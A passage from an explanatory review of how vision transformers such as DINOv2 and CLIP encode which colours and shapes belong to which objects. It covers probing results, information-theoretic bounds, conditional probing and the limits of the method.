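| 0.6 (most hidden) | 5.8 | 45.0 |
| 1.2 | 6.6 | 51.1 |
| 1.8 | 6.9 | 53.3 |
| 2.5 | 7.1 | 55.4 |
| 3.2 (least hidden) | 7.6 | 58.7 |

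Binding information rises steadily as less of each object is hidden, perhaps partly because the image itself contains more of it. In one example from the lowest camera position, a red cube covers almost all of a grey one. If nothing shows that the hidden object is a cube, no network could recover its pairing of colour and shape, but the maximum in the table still includes that pairing. Counting only objects whose colour and shape a person can make out could separate what the network loses from what the image never showed. Changing the camera's height also changes the angle and apparent size of every object, so the comparison doesn't vary occlusion alone.

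Singal found essentially no effect of occlusion on patch grouping once he compared objects of equal size. This is compatible with Huang and colleagues' result because the two studies test different abilities. Singal's probe compares only visible patches, while Huang and colleagues test whether a summary of the whole scene contains each object's colour and shape. DINOv2 could link the few visible patches of the grey cube correctly even if its summary no longer recorded that the grey object was a cube.

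For photographs, they used Visual Genome, a collection in which people have labelled objects and their attributes. They paired the 20 most common kinds of object with either 20 colours or the 20 most common attributes. The table gives the share of conditional binding information recovered.

| Network | ColorShape (%) | CLEVR (%) | Photographs, colours (%) | Photographs, attributes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
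| DINOv2-Large | 41.8 | 61.0 | 41.8 | 47.0 |
| CLIP, 224-pixel images | 47.7 | 68.1 | 45.8 | 39.9 |
| CLIP, 336-pixel images | 56.4 | 68.5 | 46.4 | 45.6 |

CLIP does better than DINOv2 on three of the four datasets, although DINOv2 did clearly better when Li and colleagues tested patch grouping. A network's score for grouping therefore predicts its score for assignment poorly, at least when researchers read assignment from a summary. CLIP's training uses a summary vector directly, which might help it here. Larger images also improved CLIP's score on every dataset, most of all on ColorShape.

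The figures for photographs are less certain than those for artificial scenes, where Huang and colleagues knew how often each combination of objects occurred. For the photographs, which came from Visual Genome, they estimated these frequencies from the labels and assumed that each object appears independently of the rest. Real objects tend to appear together, so this assumption probably overstates how much uncertainty the features leave about which of them belong together. A probe that had only learned which objects usually appear together could then receive credit for binding.

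### How firm the estimates are

Each conditional figure is the difference between two estimates, so it is not a bound on the true value. McAllester and Stratos (2018) make this point about differences between entropy estimates in general in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*. Here, a weak object probe makes the result too low, while a weak feature probe makes it too high because too little is subtracted. If the object and feature probes have errors D_O and D_F, the estimate differs from the true value by D_F − D_O, which can be positive or negative.

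On ColorShape, we can limit the damage. Knowing F as well as Z can only reduce uncertainty about the objects, so H(O|Z, F) is no larger than the object probe's loss. The conditional binding information must therefore be at least H(O|F) minus that loss:

- **Patch tokens, attention probe:** 32.9 − 3.1 = 29.8 bits, or 91%.
- **CLS token, deep probe:** 32.9 − 20.6 = 12.3 bits, or 37%.
- **CLS token, linear probe:** 32.9 − 34.2 is negative, so there is no guarantee that it reads any pairs.

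The first two figures are only slightly lower than the published 94.1% and 42.4%. Apart from chance variation in the test sample, they don't depend on how good the feature probe is.

This works only because the researchers know H(O|F). McAllester and Stratos prove that without assumptions about the data, no method can reliably guarantee more than about 2 ln N + 5 nats of mutual information from N samples. A nat is 1.44 bits, so the limit for the 9,800 test images in ColorShape is about 34 bits, less than the 36.8 bits of binding information that the attention probe recovers. Huang and colleagues can exceed the limit because they generated the images themselves, but they don't know H(O|F) exactly for photographs.

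A better way to account for features is to give them to the probe. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) train one probe on a baseline alone and another of the same type on the baseline and the representation, then compare the two. For ColorShape, the baseline would be F. Both probes would receive the features, so only information about the pairs could give the second an advantage. The researcher would no longer subtract a quadratic probe's result from a linear probe's, and 32.9 bits minus the second probe's loss would again be a lower bound.

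The choice between subtraction and conditional probing can affect conclusions. Hewitt and colleagues applied both methods to RoBERTa, a language model. With subtraction, information about parts of speech seemed to fade in later layers. Conditional probing showed that the information that faded was already available from each word on its own, while information from context lasted into deeper layers. Something similar could happen in a vision transformer if later layers dropped some features but kept information about which features are paired.

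These are lower bounds, so they can't show that information is missing. Huang and colleagues conclude that the CLS token encodes less than half of the binding information, but they acknowledge that this assumes the deep probe recovers nearly all the binding information in the token. The small difference between the quadratic and deep probes' results makes that assumption plausible but doesn't prove it, since both probes might miss the same pairs. A larger probe or more training images could raise the guaranteed 37% but not lower it.

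The method also needs a complete list of features before the experiment starts. A researcher who lists only colours and shapes will not find out whether the network binds texture or size, and many properties of real objects don't fall into neat categories. The object code also doesn't count copies, so an image with two red squares has the same code as an image with one. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021) lists representing several instances of the same object as a separate challenge, which it calls "the problem of two". Binding information therefore measures how the network assigns features to objects, but not whether it can tell instances of the same object apart.

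Finally, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a high score doesn't show that the network uses the information. CLIP's summaries contain about two-thirds of the conditional binding information in CLEVR scenes, even though CLIP did little better than chance when Koishigarina and colleagues tested it with swapped captions on scenes of the same kind. The summaries that Huang and colleagues tested included the average of the patch tokens, which CLIP doesn't use when it compares an image with a caption, so some of the binding information may have been in that average.
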